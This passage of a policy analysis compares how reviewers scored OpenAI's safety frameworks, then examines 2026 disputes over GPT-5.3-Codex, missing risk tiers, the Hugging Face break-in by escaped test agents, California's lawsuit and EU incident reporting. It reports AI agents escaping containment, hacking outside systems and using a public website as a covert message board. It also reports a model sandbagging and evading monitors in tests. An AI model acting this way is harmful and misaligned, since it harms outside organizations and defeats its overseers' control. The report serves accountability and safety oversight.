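The grading sheets list two safety documents for Anthropic, including one written for legal compliance, but only the April 2025 Preparedness Framework for OpenAI. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework six days before the deadline. Including it might have raised OpenAI's mark for identifying risks, since it adds manipulation and loss of control to the risks covered. It would have raised the safeguards mark less, because it is vaguer about safeguards than the older document.

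The checks against the Seoul text are less thorough. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists OpenAI among the companies that have published a framework, which confirms only publication. The Future of Life Institute also covered implementation, recording OpenAI's framework as published, with "implementation in progress". It recorded Anthropic's as substantially implemented, but based this on Anthropic's own survey answer.

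The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the quality of the promised policies when they fell due in February 2025. It found that ten of the 16 signatories had failed to publicly fulfill every part of the commitment, and it gave none of them a grade above B-. It credited OpenAI with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models, but judged every company's risk thresholds, including OpenAI's, vague and incomplete. OpenAI's policy was then still the 2023 version, so this criticism doesn't necessarily apply to the April 2025 thresholds.

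### Why the marks differ so much

Outside testing earned OpenAI very different marks from different reviewers. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point because it had published evidence of such testing. Stelling and colleagues read only the framework, which provides for outside tests when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them, and their method gives lower marks for that discretion. By the standard of Coggins and colleagues, the same passage is at most a request. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers looked at the tests themselves and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. They also noted that OpenAI pays some outside testers, and that by its own account the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

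These scorers measured disclosure, the quality of a text, the strength of its commitments or a mixture of practices. They also set different standards for a good mark, from a minimal step in the right direction to the practices of the nuclear industry. OpenAI's 83% for showing that it acted on some loosely worded promises is therefore consistent with its 33% for a framework that leaves most hard decisions to its leadership.

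Even the order of the companies can differ between scorings. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, because Meta's framework commits it to more and Google's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute, which also considers research and testing, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. OpenAI's rank is steadier because it publishes a lot and has a relatively detailed framework. But most of the companies score badly, so a high rank among them is weak evidence of adequacy.

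### Late and missing system cards

A company can earn all these marks for its documents without doing what the documents say. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a safety report although its framework promised to share test results. OpenAI had two less clear-cut cases in 2025.

The first was deep research, the agent for which OpenAI had promised a system card before expanding access. OpenAI launched it for subscribers to its most expensive plan on 2 February and published the card on 25 February, when it opened the agent to cheaper plans. OpenAI kept the promise as worded, but paying customers used the agent for about three weeks before the public could read its safety results.

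The second was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so wouldn't get one. The next day, OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release".

OpenAI's explanation is plausible because it had already published cards for more capable models, including GPT-4.5 and o1, and a weaker model is less likely to create a new severe risk. But OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as better at coding than GPT-4o, which did have a card. The larger problem is that the promise covered "frontier" models, and OpenAI decided which models those were. A scorer who read only the promise would have given OpenAI credit for it, and could not have known that it excluded a model released the day before.

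SB 53 has since made this kind of dispute less likely. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a developer can't avoid the required report by calling the model something else. Outsiders will still find the definition hard to apply, because OpenAI doesn't usually disclose how much computing power it used.

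## Disputed releases and incidents

Disputes over particular models and incidents give some evidence of what OpenAI does when one of its own rules would slow down a release, which its documents alone can't show. They have also revealed facts that OpenAI hadn't published, including some of what its agents did on other organizations' computers. But critics pick these cases because something seems to have gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often OpenAI follows its rules. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator had announced a ruling on any of the disputes below, so the claims that OpenAI broke a rule are still allegations.

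### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI bases this rating partly on three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on a whole network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. OpenAI doesn't regard that as proof of High capability, in part because its simulated networks have no defenders to interrupt an attack. It applied the rating anyway because it couldn't rule out High capability.

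The rating led to a dispute over the misalignment safeguards that the Preparedness Framework calls for when OpenAI uses such models internally at scale. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by deploying GPT-5.3-Codex without them (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it needs these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card.

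The Midas Project has the better case on the wording alone. The framework mentions long-range autonomy only in its description of the risk, not in the list of safeguards, where a reader would look for such a condition. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to do damage by deceiving its developer. But OpenAI could have added the condition to the list before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was trying to avoid admitting that it had neither followed nor updated its plan.

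Even on OpenAI's reading, it's unclear whether the model was exempt. OpenAI concedes it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the system card, OpenAI credits GPT-5.3-Codex with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons", although progress on a long coding task is weaker evidence of long-range autonomy than acting independently for days.

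OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two capabilities. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but treated the model as lacking autonomy because substitute tests hadn't shown any. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it might well have had to add the safeguards.

The accusation also has gaps. The safeguards concern large-scale use inside OpenAI, so selling the model to customers without them wouldn't by itself break the rule. But OpenAI's reply to Fortune was about autonomy and didn't deny large-scale internal use. The Midas Project also had to assume that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally required framework in February, more than three months before the company designated one. If it was, an honest misreading might not be a defense, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements,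 not a failure to follow the framework.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. It said the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not assign the models any of the risk tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, wrote that the framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a tier in all four risk categories.

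The framework's wording is looser than that. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It promises to "publish details of these assessments" at launch but does not promise to publish the tiers. OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it couldn't have assigned one for that risk.

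Tiers don't appear in SB 53 either, because they are OpenAI's own invention. The law requires a developer to publish a summary of the risk assessments it makes under its framework, including their results. A tier would be an obvious way to state a result, but OpenAI may choose another, so leaving out the tier is not in itself a violation, though it could be one if the summary gives no result at all.

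OpenAI published its cyber offense result as a Preparedness Framework rating rather than a tier. It rated Astra Critical, which corresponds to Tier 3. Readers can convert the ratings for biological and chemical threats to tiers in the same way.

The Midas Project's complaint is more convincing for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, so readers have no rating to translate. OpenAI did publish relevant tests. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that the model could deliberately underperform in tests undetected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when they asked it to carry out sabotage. Under more ordinary conditions, Astra looked safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for more serious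 misbehavior.

These results matter for the choice of tier because a Tier 2 model can reliably evade monitoring. Astra sometimes did so under adversarial conditions, which might put it just below Tier 2 or just inside it. Readers have much of the evidence but not OpenAI's conclusion about which tier applies.

OpenAI can answer that the law requires a summary, not a verdict in a particular format, and that most of its loss-of-control tiers are exploratory. However, OpenAI states that its internal model report is what California calls a transparency report. If the internal report on Astra gives a tier for loss of control, the public version omits one of that report's main results. If it gives none, OpenAI either judged a tier inappropriate or impracticable, or didn't follow its own procedure.

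In its reply to Fortune, OpenAI repeated that it was "confident" in its compliance, pointed to the findings in its system cards, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The reply didn't settle the matter, and no authority has announced a decision on the missing tiers.

### The Hugging Face attack and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it.

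The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and on a more capable unreleased model. Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that several outside experts argued these models had already reached the Critical threshold. If so, the Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development applied to both models.

As with Tier 3, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it can carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models qualified, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. He conceded that the flaws might not have been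 severe enough to meet the "all severity levels" requirement. A break-in at one company also doesn't show that a model could do the same to many critical systems.

Neither doubt affects the alternative test, which a single attack might satisfy. Whether this attack did so depends on how new the agents' strategy was and how well defended Hugging Face was, which are both matters of judgment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works.

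In July, OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, saying it was conducting a review with outside advisers. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but Astra had played no part in the attack. The post didn't separately discuss the rating of the unreleased model involved in the attack.

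OpenAI's later decision to rate Astra as Critical therefore doesn't prove the critics right about the July models, but it raises the question of whether OpenAI followed the rule on halting development in Astra's case. In August, OpenAI paused only those internal activities with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. It also introduced stricter isolation, stronger protection of model weights, and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent. The framework allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, so a partial pause could comply if these measures met that standard. Outsiders can't check this against the framework, because OpenAI had never defined the standard in it.

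The timing is also awkward for OpenAI. In February, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In August, it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It began adding protections at once but took more than three weeks to rate the model Critical. It released Astra on 3 September.

The attack also undermined OpenAI's position on GPT-5.3-Codex. Agents that work for days without direction appear to have long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity. So even on OpenAI's own reading, large-scale internal use of such a model would seem to require misalignment safeguards. Johnston asked where those safeguards were. OpenAI might argue that a test is not a deployment, but then the rule would not cover some of its riskiest work.

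### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. The statute could still play a part, because the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets plaintiffs use it to raise violations of other laws.

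Bonta has good reasons to rely on the older laws. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage from the Hugging Face attack. Under public nuisance law, he can argue that unsafe testing endangers the public without showing that it could cause a catastrophe. Besides fines, he is asking for an injunction and abatement, which are court orders to stop or repair the harm.

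Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it had robust monitoring and secure test environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He doesn't identify those policies in the introduction, so he may not be claiming that OpenAI broke the Preparedness Framework. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.

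Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and testing its models. This can be justified in testing, because a tester may need a model without its usual refusals to find out what it can do. But the test environment then has to contain the model, and Bonta argues that OpenAI continued despite evidence that the environment couldn't do so.

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure, which a scorer could not have found in OpenAI's framework, suggests that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event. But it is hard to interpret, because it comes from OpenAI's opponent in court and Bonta doesn't explain in the introduction what counts as losing control or how serious most of the cases were. He also accuses OpenAI of refusing to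 give details of all the incidents it knows about and of answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment on the day of the filing, but its article, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), included no reply. A legal nonprofit brought a separate suit over the same attack under California's computer crime law, which OpenAI has called completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

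OpenAI described the attack in July as "unprecedented", while Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". Both could be true, since a company can foresee something that has never happened. The complaint notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it had no reason to prepare for one.

### Incident reports and questions in the EU

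The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". But many terms in its definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. A disruption of critical infrastructure, for example, must be "serious and irreversible" to count. The Code of Practice is somewhat clearer in that it sets a deadline specifically for serious cybersecurity breaches.

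OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. However, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that the company had filed no formal report on an earlier incident at RubyGems, an online registry of software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The RubyGems incident took place in May but became public only four months later, when independent security researchers described it.

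The researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site but said they were seeking internet access for harmless tasks and public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaws. Ruby Central, which runs RubyGems, suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

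Whether OpenAI had to report the RubyGems incident depends on disputed facts. A four-day freeze on new accounts is disruptive but hardly "irreversible", so it doesn't clearly meet the Act's test for infrastructure. If OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a security flaw, that might count as a serious breach under the Code, but harmless browsing would not. The date OpenAI discovered its agents' role also matters, because the Code's deadlines run from then.

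Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be reading its duty to report incidents narrowly. The company also filed no report on a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. If OpenAI reports only incidents as serious as the Hugging Face attack, officials could miss smaller failures that might have warned them of one. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) identifies a similar gap in the law, under which the Hugging Face attack was reportable but future incidents may not be.

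Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organizations. The AI Office had sent both companies formal requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Its first requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, on security, the office wants to know whether models run in environments they can't escape.

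OpenAI might be able to challenge the inquiry, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. A Commission official replied that the office won't police testing itself, but the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, and Euronews noted that the incident affected customers in the EU.

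Scannell's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of putting a product into service, but the Commission's reading better fits the purpose of a law about systemic risk. An attack harms its victims whether or not the model that carried it out is on sale. Without the Commission's reading, a company could face stricter duties for a finished product than for an experimental model with fewer safeguards.

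In September, a Commission spokesperson warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far, the AI Office has only asked OpenAI for information and has not announced any finding that the company broke the Act.
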